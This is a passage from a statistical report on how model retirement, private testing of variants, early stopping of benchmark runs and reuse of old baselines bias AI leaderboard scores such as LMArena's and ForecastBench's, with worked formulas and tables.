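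Comparative scores resist drift because both answers in a contest face the same voter and prompt, so anything that affects both equally tends to cancel out. Bradley-Terry ratings are only relative, so LMArena put ratings from different months on one scale by fixing the rating of one frozen model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. Comparative scores can still drift when a change favours some models over others, as the new interface and the new Gemma judge both did.

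Absolute drift can also affect comparative ratings through the way votes without a winner are counted. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always takes 66.5% of decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. If the remaining votes count as half a win for each model, the stronger model's overall score drops from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from 82 to 65 rating points. A new model tested only in the later period would therefore get a smaller lead over the same opponent than it would have got earlier, even though decisive votes split between the two in the same proportions.

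## Which AI models are stopped, retired or selected because of their scores?

AI models leave evaluation pools for many reasons, but only decisions that depend on scores could cause the kind of bias that early stopping causes in a trial. Examples include a leaderboard retiring models that do worse than cheaper ones, a company testing several versions privately and publishing the best one, and an evaluator ending a benchmark run early because of the scores so far.

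### Arena's retirement rule

In early 2025, LMArena could retire a model from voting after 3,000 votes if its series had two more recent models "and/or" if more than three companies offered models that cost no more and were "strictly better" by overall Arena score. Singh and colleagues object that "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. They also point out that prices vary between hosts, and that the rule does not define how large a lead in score counts as better.

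The second ground resembles stopping a trial arm for futility, with the first 3,000 votes as the interim data. But the rule was looser than a trial's, because LMArena could check a model at any time after 3,000 votes and did not have to retire a model that met the conditions.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, no longer sets a minimum number of votes. It lets Arena retire a model if, for example, the public can no longer access it, its series has a newer version, or several companies offer models that are cheaper and strictly better by Arena score. Arena still had this rule in October 2026.

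Only the last of these reasons depends directly on the votes. A company might replace a model sooner if it scored badly, but companies would probably release most successors anyway. Readers can rarely tell from Arena's log which reason applied. On 24 June 2026, Arena removed a preview version of Qwen 3.7 Plus from its vision leaderboard and added the final version the same day, so this was presumably a replacement. On 18 June, it had removed Muse Spark from its coding leaderboard without giving a reason in the log, and it added Muse Spark 1.1 to that leaderboard three weeks later.

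Luck matters most for models close to the cut-off. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose Arena retired every model whose rating was below a fixed cut-off after 3,000 votes. Half of the time, it would retire a model whose true rating was exactly at the cut-off, and that model's final rating would then be about 5 points too low on average. It would almost always retire a model whose true rating was 30 points below the cut-off, so that model's final rating would be nearly unbiased. Arena retires a model on this ground only if several cheaper models are better, which suggests that most of the models it retires this way are well below the cut-off.

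### Models that hardly appear any more

A model can also remain officially in the pool but almost never be shown to visitors. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models took part in an average of ten or fewer contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025, while LMArena's list of retired models had only 47 entries. Counting these silent withdrawals as well as the official ones, the pool had lost 88% to 89% of open-weight and open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

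Scores partly explain these silent withdrawals, because LMArena used scores to decide how often each model appeared. A new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, and a weight of 1 after its release. The ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3, so each would appear about three times as often as an ordinary older model. Unreleased models in private tests also counted as new, so they took contests away from public models.

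In the contests that Singh and colleagues sampled, a single model's share of a day's contests peaked at 34% for both Google and OpenAI, and at 3.3% for the startup Reka. These shares are rough because the team collected only about 150 contests a day. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve its users' experience.

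Showing a model less often is milder than stopping an arm. It is closer to the bandit experiments in which sampling that favours arms that look good makes their averages slightly too low. Models shown less often also get fewer new votes to correct the effect of early luck on their scores.

LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded models retired from voting since 15 June 2025. A model kept in the pool at a very low sampling weight would not have to appear on that list.

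### How retiring one model can reorder the others

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to show how retiring a model can affect a ranking when the mix of tasks changes. They simulated 2,000 contests between four invented models on two types of task. The first 1,000 contests were mostly on task 1, and the rest shifted towards task 2. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other, model D left after the first 1,000 contests. The table gives the expected score of the first model in each pairing, with a tie counted as half a win.

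| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

When D left early, the Bradley-Terry ratings placed A and D too low and B and C too high. The expected order can be calculated from the win probabilities, assuming that the first half uses only task 1, the second half uses only task 2, and all pairs still in the pool meet equally often. The order is A, B, D, C if all four models stay throughout, and B, A, C, D if D leaves halfway.

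D falls below C because the tasks changed. D is weak on task 1 and beats both B and C on task 2, but it leaves the pool before task 2 is added, so its rating reflects only the old mix of tasks.

A and B would swap places even if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. A does particularly well against D, and once D is gone, a smaller share of A's contests are against D. A single strength score per model cannot represent A's advantage over one particular opponent, so the ratings depend on how often each pair meets.

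Arena says it reweights votes so that its scores stay unbiased no matter how often it samples each model. In this example, giving every pair equal weight would put A back ahead of B if the mix of tasks had not changed. It would not correct for the change in tasks, because D has no contests on task 2 to reweight.

The simulation shows that retiring a model can reorder a ranking, but not how often this happens on Arena, because the win probabilities are invented. They are also extreme, since B has a 90% chance of beating D on one task and a 20% chance on the other. D leaves at a fixed time regardless of its results, so the reordering comes from drift and the limits of the rating formula, not from the stopping bias found in platform trials.

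Retirement can also break the links that contests create between models. In another simulation with invented strengths, Singh and colleagues let only some pairs of seven models compete, and the ratings put four of the seven in the wrong order. If no contest connects two groups of models, or if one group wins every contest against the other, the Bradley-Terry formula cannot determine how far apart the groups are.

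### Testing in private and publishing the best

Arena also tests unreleased models under code names. A company can enter several variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena publishes scores only for those the company decides to release. But once a test of a public model has started, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the result.

To estimate the extent of private testing, Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers suggested that Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, while Google tested 10 and Reka tested one. Meta published one model, which took second place. The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers and cover only three months.

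The team also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is normal statistical noise. Each interval extends about 21 points in either direction, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 15 points. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more in roughly a quarter of such tests. But a company that always publishes the better of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average, because it picks the score with the more favorable random error.

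This gain depends on the number of variants, M, and the number of votes per variant, n. Suppose the variants are identical and face opponents of about the same strength.

1. Each variant should win half of its contests, and the standard error of its measured win rate is 0.5/√n.
2. Ratings use the logarithm of the odds, which changes by about four times as much as the win rate when the win rate is near 50%. The standard error of the log-odds is therefore 2/√n.
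3. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points. The standard error of a rating is therefore about 347/√n points.
4. The chance that one variant's rating is more than t standard errors too high shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among M variants, the expected number this lucky is about M × e^(−t²/2).
5. This number falls to one when t = √(2 ln M), so the luckiest variant is typically about that many standard errors too high.

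Multiplying the results of steps 3 and 5 gives

average excess ≈ 347 × √(2 ln M / n).

Quadrupling the votes halves the excess, but going from 10 to 100 variants increases it by only about 40%. The formula somewhat overestimates the excess for realistic numbers of variants, so the next table uses the exact average of the highest of M normally distributed errors.

| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 30,000 votes each |
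|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 5 points |

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and found an excess of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with LMArena's objections, also derives the excess from the number of variants and votes, and calls it tiny. Eleven points is small compared with the differences between most models, but larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026. Arena's current policy allows private tests to end after 1,000 votes. With that many votes per variant, LMArena's estimate would rise to about 19 points, because the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

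Much of the dispute was about larger estimates. *Feedback on Figure 7* criticizes a simulated gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. The paper by Singh and colleagues now puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points in its main text and appendix, although a summary of its findings still mentions about 100 points from only 10 variants. The 50-point figure is the better one to use because the appendix describes how the team calculated it.

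Most of those 50 points reflect real differences in strength between the simulated variants. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above average, their measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck in the voting contributes a standard deviation of only 6. On average, about 47 of the 50 points would therefore be real and about 3 would be luck. If all 20 variants were identical, luck would add about 12 points to the top score. Real differences make the published score more accurate because luck has less influence on which variant comes first.

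LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good answer to the charge that the published score is wrong, but a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness, because a company that tests 27 variants is more likely to find a strong one than a company that tests one. LMArena says any company can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

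The variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an automated judge, so the result does not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

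### How quickly fresh votes remove the excess

LMArena also argued that the excess disappears as fresh votes arrive after the release. The company chose the variant before these votes were cast, so the choice does not inflate them. If the public score combines n votes from the private test with f fresh votes, roughly n/(n + f) of the excess remains. An 11-point excess from 3,000 test votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 fresh votes, and to 1.1 points after 27,000.

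In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. It had previously published the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes in total. Under the plan, about half of the original excess in a model's score would remain when LMArena removed the label, unless it also discarded the votes from the test.

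On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every released model that it first tested anonymously, even if the company tested only one variant. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Arena's policy does not define "enough", so readers cannot work out how much of the excess may remain.

### Stopping a benchmark run early

Literal early stopping is becoming common on benchmarks with fixed tasks, because running a model on every task can be expensive. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool called optstop from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that has a stated probability (97% by default) of containing the model's true score, given the data and some prior assumptions. In Pilditch's tests, a run could stop once this interval was narrower than 5 percentage points.

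The tool applies the rule to single questions, which it asks several times, and to whole groups of questions. As a fallback, it can also stop when further answers hardly narrow the interval. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues long enough to have a fair chance of recording a rare success. This matters for dangerous abilities, where even an occasional success can be important.

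Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings with about 200 questions, each asked ten times. Every run continued to the end, while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have cut the number of answers by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is accurate enough to tell whether a model solves 50% or 80% of the problems, but the largest error could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores are 0.01 apart.

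Stopping a run once its score is precise enough causes very little bias, because the decision doesn't depend directly on whether the score is high or low. There is some bias when answers are either right or wrong, since results near 0% or 100% vary less and reach the required precision sooner. If a model's true score is 80%, its run is slightly more likely to stop early after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. The formula for the bias of a stopped average gives a good approximation here, (2p − 1)/n, where p is the true score and n is the number of answers in a typical run. For this model, with a simple 97% interval 5 points wide, n is about 1,200 and the score is too high by about 0.05 percentage points on average.

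Other rules are closer to those in clinical trials. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a trial method to compare two models after each batch of tasks. It uses software written for clinical trials and includes efficacy and futility stopping. These rules depend on which model is ahead, so they exaggerate the difference between the models, just as early stopping exaggerates a drug's effect.

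The framework can also stop a run once a single model's score is precise enough. On data from 206 vision models, stopping at an uncertainty of ±2.5 points reduced the evaluation required by 80%. The reduction is usually much smaller when the aim is to separate two similar models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that telling close models apart may require almost all of the tasks.

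### What a valid sequential interval guarantees

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator chooses the number of tasks in advance and calculates the interval once. An evaluator who checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks convincing has many chances to be misled. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times during each run. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false conclusion about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

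A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is a series of intervals with a guarantee that covers all of them at once. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that even one interval misses the true value is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every task and stop for any reason.

Khosravi and Huo build their version from imaginary bets. To test whether model A is better than model B, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on A in every task. If A is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is strong evidence that A is better, however many times the evaluator has checked the results. For a whole leaderboard, the method combines such bets for all pairs of models.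 In the simulation with six equal models, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

The method also lets an evaluator retire models because of their scores without losing the guarantee. With 395 models, it could identify the top three on MMLU after 6.2% of the full set of answers. But the evaluator must fix the list of models at the start and cannot bring a retired model back. The guarantee does not cover models added later, and late additions are what cause problems in platform trials.

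A score can be biased even when its interval is valid. If a model's run stops after a lucky start, its score can be too high on average. The interval is wide enough to allow for that luck, but readers can't see it on a leaderboard that shows only scores.

### Which errors could reach other models?

The next table lists ways each practice could affect other models, judging from how the practice works. Nobody seems to have measured these effects.

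| Practice | Do scores influence it? | Effect on the model's own score | Possible effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena retires a model that is no longer accessible | Usually not | No bias from stopping | Loses a link between old and new models |
| Arena retires a model because cheaper ones are better | Yes | Too low if the model was near the cut-off | Loses a link, and its past opponents keep their good luck |
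| Arena shows leading models more often | Yes | Slightly too low on average | Changes which opponents have precise ratings |
| A company publishes the best of several variants | Yes | Too high until enough fresh votes arrive | Makes new models look worse beside it |
| An evaluator stops at a set precision | Barely | Almost none | Almost none |
| An evaluator stops when one model leads or trails | Yes | Exaggerates the difference | Passes on the error if others reuse the score |

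On a benchmark with fixed tasks, an error in one model's stored score can affect how a later model is judged only if someone compares the later model with that score. If a company's published score is 10 points too high, every later model compared directly with it looks 10 points worse than it should. The error is in the selected model's score, so running that model again for the new comparison would remove it.

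In an arena, errors can also spread through opponents. If a model does badly by chance, its opponents do well by chance, and their ratings rise slightly. Further contests with that model would gradually correct those ratings. If Arena retires the model because of its bad results, those contests never take place, and later models face opponents whose ratings are still somewhat too high. Of the practices in the table, retiring a model for bad results is the most like stopping Arm 1 for futility.

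Private testing could push opponents' ratings in the other direction. If Arena counted votes from the published variant's contests but dropped those from the withdrawn variants' contests, opponents would keep the contests in which they had been unlucky and lose many in which they had been lucky. Arena's policy does not specify what happens to these votes.

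## Does the trial bias arise when a new AI model is compared with an old baseline?

The bias can arise, but only if three conditions hold together, and many pools fail at least one of them. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this question, so the answer below is derived from the trial result. Figures without a named source are calculations, not measurements.

### What the bias requires

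Suppose an operator compares a new model with a baseline model, and some of the baseline's data are older than the new model. Before adding the new model, the operator looked at an earlier model's scores and decided whether to keep it. The new model's estimated lead over the baseline has a marginal bias if

1. the estimate reuses old baseline results,
2. the weight of those results depends on whether the operator kept the earlier model, and
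3. the operator's decision depended on the same noisy results.

To see why, let e be the chance error in the old baseline results after any correction for drift, and let W be their weight in the estimate. If the old results are too low, the new model looks too good, so they add −W × e to its estimated lead. Errors in data from after the decision average zero. Since e also averages zero over all repetitions,

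marginal bias = −E(W × e) = −Cov(W, e).

The covariance is zero if the analysis never uses old results, if it always gives them the same weight, or if the weight changes for reasons unrelated to luck. The trial formula is the special case in which W equals r when Arm 1 continues and zero when it stops.

As in a trial, a conditional bias can arise even when the weight on the old baseline results is fixed. If the earlier model is more likely to be kept when the baseline scored low by chance, any fixed weight carries some of that error into the new model's comparison with the baseline.

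Drift alone does not meet the conditions, because it moves the baseline's true level without linking the weight of the old data to luck.

Arena's retirement rule depends only partly on scores. Singh and colleagues suggest instead retiring the lowest-scoring 30% within each of three groups: proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. They aim to treat the groups equally, and their rule would be more transparent than the current one. It would also make every retirement depend on scores, as a futility rule does in a trial.

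Even then, luck matters only in close decisions. Suppose the earlier model's true pass rate is 10 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and each has attempted 500 tasks. The earlier model would score below the baseline by chance less than once in a thousand times, so its survival is almost no evidence that it was lucky. With pass rates near 50%, the bias in a later model's period-adjusted estimate would be 0.002 percentage points, about 1/300 of what it would be if the earlier model and the baseline were equally good. The trial bias is negligible where successive generations of models differ this much.

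### Three analyses of one comparison

The trial example applies directly to AI models if every result comes from a new task or vote. In the AI version, a baseline and an earlier model each produce 150 results with a standard deviation of 1. The operator drops the earlier model if its average is below the baseline's, then adds a new model and collects 150 more results from each model still in the pool. The baseline and the earlier model are equally good, and all scores rise by 0.15 between the two rounds of collection.

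The table shows the average error in the new model's lead under three analyses. In the fresh-baseline analysis, the operator reruns the baseline alongside the new model and ignores the old results.

| Analysis | Error from drift | Error from stopping, earlier model kept | Error from stopping, earlier model dropped | Marginal bias from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | +0.075 | +0.023 | −0.023 | 0 |
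| Period-adjusted | 0 | +0.023 | 0 | +0.0115 |
| Fresh baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With pooling, the two kinds of error add together and overstate the new model's lead by 0.098 if the operator kept the earlier model and by 0.052 if not. Period adjustment removes the larger error but leaves the smaller one, so switching to it from pooling reduces the bias considerably without eliminating it.

Pooling has no marginal bias from stopping because the old results make up half of the baseline data whether or not the earlier model is dropped. That share can change if the operator reassigns a dropped model's slots. Chen and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena changes how often it samples each model as models join and leave. Suppose the free slots go to the baseline, so that it produces 300 new results instead of 150. The old results then make up a third of the baseline data if the earlier model was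 dropped, and half if it stayed. The errors from stopping are −0.015 after a drop and +0.023 otherwise, so they no longer cancel, and the marginal bias is about +0.004. The error from drift also depends on the decision, at 0.05 after a drop and 0.075 otherwise.

### The size of the bias in AI evaluations

Many AI benchmarks record only whether a model passes or fails each task. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard deviation of one result is 0.5. With n results per model and period, the standard error of the earlier model's lead is 0.5 × √(2/n). The conditional bias is this standard error times 0.798 (the average lead a surviving model gains by chance, in standard errors) times the weight of 1/4, which comes to 0.14/√n. The table converts this to percentage points.

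| Results per model and period | Bias if the earlier model is kept | Marginal bias | Standard error of the new model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 21 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The first row is approximate because ties are common in such small samples. Two equally good models that each attempt ten tasks will tie about 18% of the time. The exact bias is 3.7 points if the operator keeps a tied model and 5.3 points if the operator drops it.

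Such small samples occur mostly in comparisons with people. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans in a World of LLMs* (2025) examined 59 studies that compared language models with human experts, mostly in medicine. Nearly 80% used fewer than ten experts, and half used one or two. These studies can have far more than ten results because each expert may answer many questions, but extra answers from the same few people add little precision if experts differ a lot.

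In larger samples, drift causes more bias than stopping does. A drift of 0.15 standard deviations equals 7.5 percentage points here, and simple pooling adds half of that, 3.75 points, to the new model's lead at any sample size. The bias from stopping falls below 3.75 points once there are more than about 14 results per model and period, and at 3,000 results it is about one-fifteenth of the bias from drift.

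### Why every new model inherits the same error

A platform trial might add one or two treatments after an interim analysis, while an evaluation pool can add dozens of models and compare them all with the same old baseline results. If those results happen to be too low, every new model's lead is too high by the same amount, and testing more models does not reduce this shared error.

In the example with 150 results, the conditional bias of 0.023 is about a fifth of the standard error for a single new model. If someone averages the leads of many new models to ask whether recent AI has overtaken the baseline, the new models' own chance errors average out, but the baseline's does not. The bias is still 0.023, but that is now about a third of the remaining standard error, which is around 0.07 and comes from chance error in the baseline estimate. All the new models share both that error and the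 bias.

The shared error cancels when new models from the same period are compared with each other. For example, it can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether AI has passed a human baseline, but it doesn't affect which new model ranks first.

### Benchmarks with fixed tasks

Running the baseline again removes the bias only if the random error in the new score is independent of the error in the old one. On a benchmark with fixed tasks, the baseline attempts the same tasks each time. Suppose there are 150 tasks, sampled from a much larger set of possible tasks, and a model always gives the same result on the same task. The second run then produces the same score, with the same error from the sampling of tasks, so the bias remains.

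If the earlier model beat the baseline and stayed, the 150 tasks probably suit the baseline slightly worse than typical tasks do. The baseline's average on them is 0.046 lower than its average over all possible tasks, and running it on them again reproduces this shortfall exactly. The new model's results did not affect the decision to keep the earlier model, so its average has no such bias. Its lead over the baseline is therefore 0.046 too high, or 2.3 percentage points at pass rates near 50%. This is twice the error from simple pooling, because all of the baseline's results, rather than half, come from tasks that influenced the decision.

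If the earlier model lost and the operator dropped it, the new model's lead is 0.046 too low. The weight of the reused tasks is the same in both cases, so the marginal bias is zero.

None of this matters if only the 150 tasks are of interest. A company that wants to automate 150 particular procedures needs to know how well each model does on those, and rerunning the baseline gives a correct comparison. The error appears when people treat the benchmark as a sample of something broader, such as programming ability.

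The size of the error also depends on whether the same tasks are hard for every model. Tasks that are hard for every model add little error because they lower all the scores together. If half of the variation in results came from this shared difficulty, the error would fall from 0.046 to 0.033. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Error in the new model's lead if the earlier model is kept |
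|---|---|
| The three models' strengths on particular tasks are unrelated | +0.046 |
| Half of the variation is random and differs from run to run | +0.023 |
| The new model's strengths correlate with the baseline's (0.5) | +0.023 |
| The new model's strengths correlate with the earlier model's (0.5) | +0.069 |
| Only these 150 tasks matter | 0 |

The new model's correlation with the earlier model matters because the new model is often a direct successor. If the tasks happened to favour the earlier model, they will probably also favour a successor with similar strengths. The successor then benefits both from tasks that suit it and from tasks that do not suit the baseline.

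### When the winner becomes the baseline

A related problem arises when the operator replaces the baseline. Krotka and colleagues cite work by Greenstreet and others on trials in which a successful treatment becomes the new control. Researchers must then decide whether to keep the data from before the change, and this choice can substantially alter the conditional false positive rate and power for other treatments.

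The AI counterpart is to compare each new model with the highest stored score so far. In the example, the baseline and the earlier model are equally good, and whichever scores higher becomes the standard. Its stored average is 0.046 too high because it scored higher partly by luck, so every later model looks 0.046 too weak. This error is the same whichever of the two becomes the standard, so it doesn't cancel out across histories. The marginal bias is therefore −0.046, four times as large as that of the period-adjusted estimator and in the opposite direction.

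Comparing a new model with the top old score meets the conditions for a marginal bias because the operator uses the old scores to choose which one to reuse. The error grows with the number of old models the operator chooses from. With ten equally good models, 500 tasks and pass rates near 50%, the top score would be 3.4 percentage points too high on average if the models' strengths on particular tasks were unrelated. Leading models usually differ in true ability, which makes the error smaller.

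### Arenas

When an arena retires a model, it stops collecting votes on that model but still uses the old votes to fit the ratings. A small arena with three equally strong models shows how this affects a new model: a baseline, an earlier model and a newcomer. In each period, the arena compares every pair of models present 1,000 times. The operator keeps the earlier model only if it leads the baseline after the first period.

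1. After 1,000 contests, the earlier model's lead over the baseline has a standard error of 11 rating points. If it survives, its lead averages 8.8 points, all of it luck.
2. Another 1,000 contests between the two halve this error to 4.4 points.
3. The newcomer's lead over the baseline combines their direct contests with an indirect comparison through the earlier model. The indirect comparison is noisier and gets 40% of the weight.
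4. The newcomer's rating is therefore 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.8 points too high relative to the baseline. It is also 1.8 points too low relative to the earlier model.

If the operator retires the earlier model, the new model is never matched against it. The old votes stay in the fit but don't affect the comparison between the new model and the baseline, so that comparison is unbiased. The marginal bias is 0.9 points. As with the period-adjusted estimator, the error occurs only if the earlier model stays.

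The error shrinks as more baseline models are added. With K equally strong baselines, the newcomer's rating is too high relative to theirs by the survivor's initial luck divided by 2K + 3. If the earlier model spreads its 1,000 contests per period over ten baselines instead of one, the error falls from 1.8 points to 0.4.

Retirement causes a larger error in comparisons with the retired model itself. Its rating stays 8.8 points too low, which overstates the new model's lead over it by the same amount. Measuring progress by the gap between current and retired models could therefore slightly exaggerate that progress.

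Past opponents' lucky results against the retired model still count toward their ratings. If the operator's decision to retire the model depended only on the model's overall record, its bad luck, measured in rating points, was on average the same against every opponent. The opponents' ratings then rise together, and comparisons among them stay roughly correct. The errors may not cancel if the decision also depended on the scores of particular rivals. For example, Arena can retire a model because several cheaper ones score higher, which is more likely when those cheaper models have been lucky.

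The miniature works only because its models are equally strong and meet equally often. A real arena has hundreds of models, uneven numbers of contests and many retirements at different times. A computer has to search for the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. No closed formula for the bias is available, so an operator would have to estimate it by simulating the whole arena many times under its own retirement rule.

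Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, approximate how all the ratings would change if a single vote counted for more or less. This is faster than refitting the rating model. They add up these effects to study what happens when an AI model and all its votes are removed, and find that removing an influential model can reorder much of a ranking. Arena keeps the votes of retired models, so their result shows how much other ratings depend on one model's votes, not how retiring that model would affect them.

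In the same study, the top models in a dataset of 57,477 human votes on 64 models were so close that deleting five carefully chosen votes changed which one came first. An error of 0.4 points could also swap two models that close together, but so could chance.

### Old human control groups

Reusing old results is most tempting when the baseline is a group of people, because people are expensive to recruit and can't be retested as they were the first time. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview medical cases that earlier studies had given to doctors and to GPT-4, and used the earlier results as what they call historical controls.

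In one experiment, the controls included doctors who had answered questions about how to manage five patients. Doctors with conventional resources, such as internet search, gave 199 responses, and doctors who could also use GPT-4 gave 176. O1-preview scored 49 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). On six diagnostic cases, it scored 20 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with an interval from just below zero to 41.

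These two experiments had no new doctors, so the old ones always get the full weight and stopping causes no marginal bias. Conditional bias could arise if researchers reused only the cases where GPT-4 had beaten the doctors, since the doctors would tend to have done unusually badly on those. Nothing suggests that Brodeur and colleagues chose their cases this way. If they had, and a GPT-4 only as good as the doctors had a 50% chance of winning, the error would be 0.4 standard errors, or roughly 4 points. That is small compared with a lead of 49 points, but less so compared with a lead of 20.

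### ForecastBench's superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to the design of a platform trial. It asks AI models for the probability of future events and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, while models answer new questions every two weeks.

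Forecasts receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Later questions may be easier or harder than the ones the superforecasters answered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the benchmark's correction:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

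For questions generated from public data, such as economic statistics, a regression estimates difficulty using one term for each forecaster and one for each question. This is the period-adjusted regression with questions in place of periods. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters. Models that answered both older and newer questions link the two, as Arm 1 does in a trial.

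The stopping bias would arise if these linking models stayed in the analysis because they had done well. They would then have been lucky in 2024, and their later results would tend to be worse. Because of this decline, the regression would overestimate the difficulty of the newer questions and overrate new models. But Dominus reports that models leave the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, whatever their scores. Under that rule, the weight of the old data does not depend on luck.

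The other half of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of each of these questions is the Brier score of its market price. The market price is included in every round and no operator can retire it for a bad score, so this half has no stopping bias either.

Other weaknesses remain. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is partly extrapolated, because humans and current models answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, raises a similar concern. Its July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

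The superforecasters' published score can change without any new forecasts. Dominus found that their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market price stayed the same. The index includes the average difficulty of all questions, which had risen by 37%. This change affected every forecaster's index, so it could not by itself alter the ranking, but comparing a new model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have given the wrong gap.

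### Reusing patients and trial participants

The bias could be larger in one trial design for medical AI than in a platform trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design, called BRIDGE, for models that flag high-risk patients. Suppose a trial has tested an older model by randomly assigning the patients it flagged to extra screening or standard care. To test an updated model, researchers first apply it to the earlier patients' records. They reuse the results of patients whom both models flag, and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags.

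The older of two breast cancer models also flagged 46.6% of the patients flagged by the newer one. In simulated screening trials, reusing data from these patients cut the required enrolment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

BRIDGE reuses patients from both groups of the old trial, so any luck in the old comparison of those patients carries over in full. Suppose the first trial had 150 patients per group, the extra screening had no effect, and researchers test the updated model only if the first result was positive. The old difference is then 0.092 too high on average. If patients flagged by both models supply 46.6% of the new estimate, that estimate is 0.043 too high, nearly twice the error in the platform trial.

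Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for valid reuse. It covers whether the patients, outcomes, treatments and use of the model were similar in both trials, which guards against drift. It has no item on whether the first trial stopped early or whether its result influenced the decision to run the second.

Human uplift trials randomly assign people to work on a task with or without an AI model. No published uplift trial seems to have reused its control group for a later model release, so this last case is hypothetical. Suppose a laboratory tests model A against a group without AI. A year later, it wants to test model B, using both a new control group and the old one. If people using model A did better than the control group, the laboratory includes model A again and uses it to measure drift. Otherwise, it drops model A and the old controls. This meets all the conditions for a marginal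 bias. With 150 people per group, the estimate of model B's effect would be 0.023 standard deviations too high whenever model A was included again.

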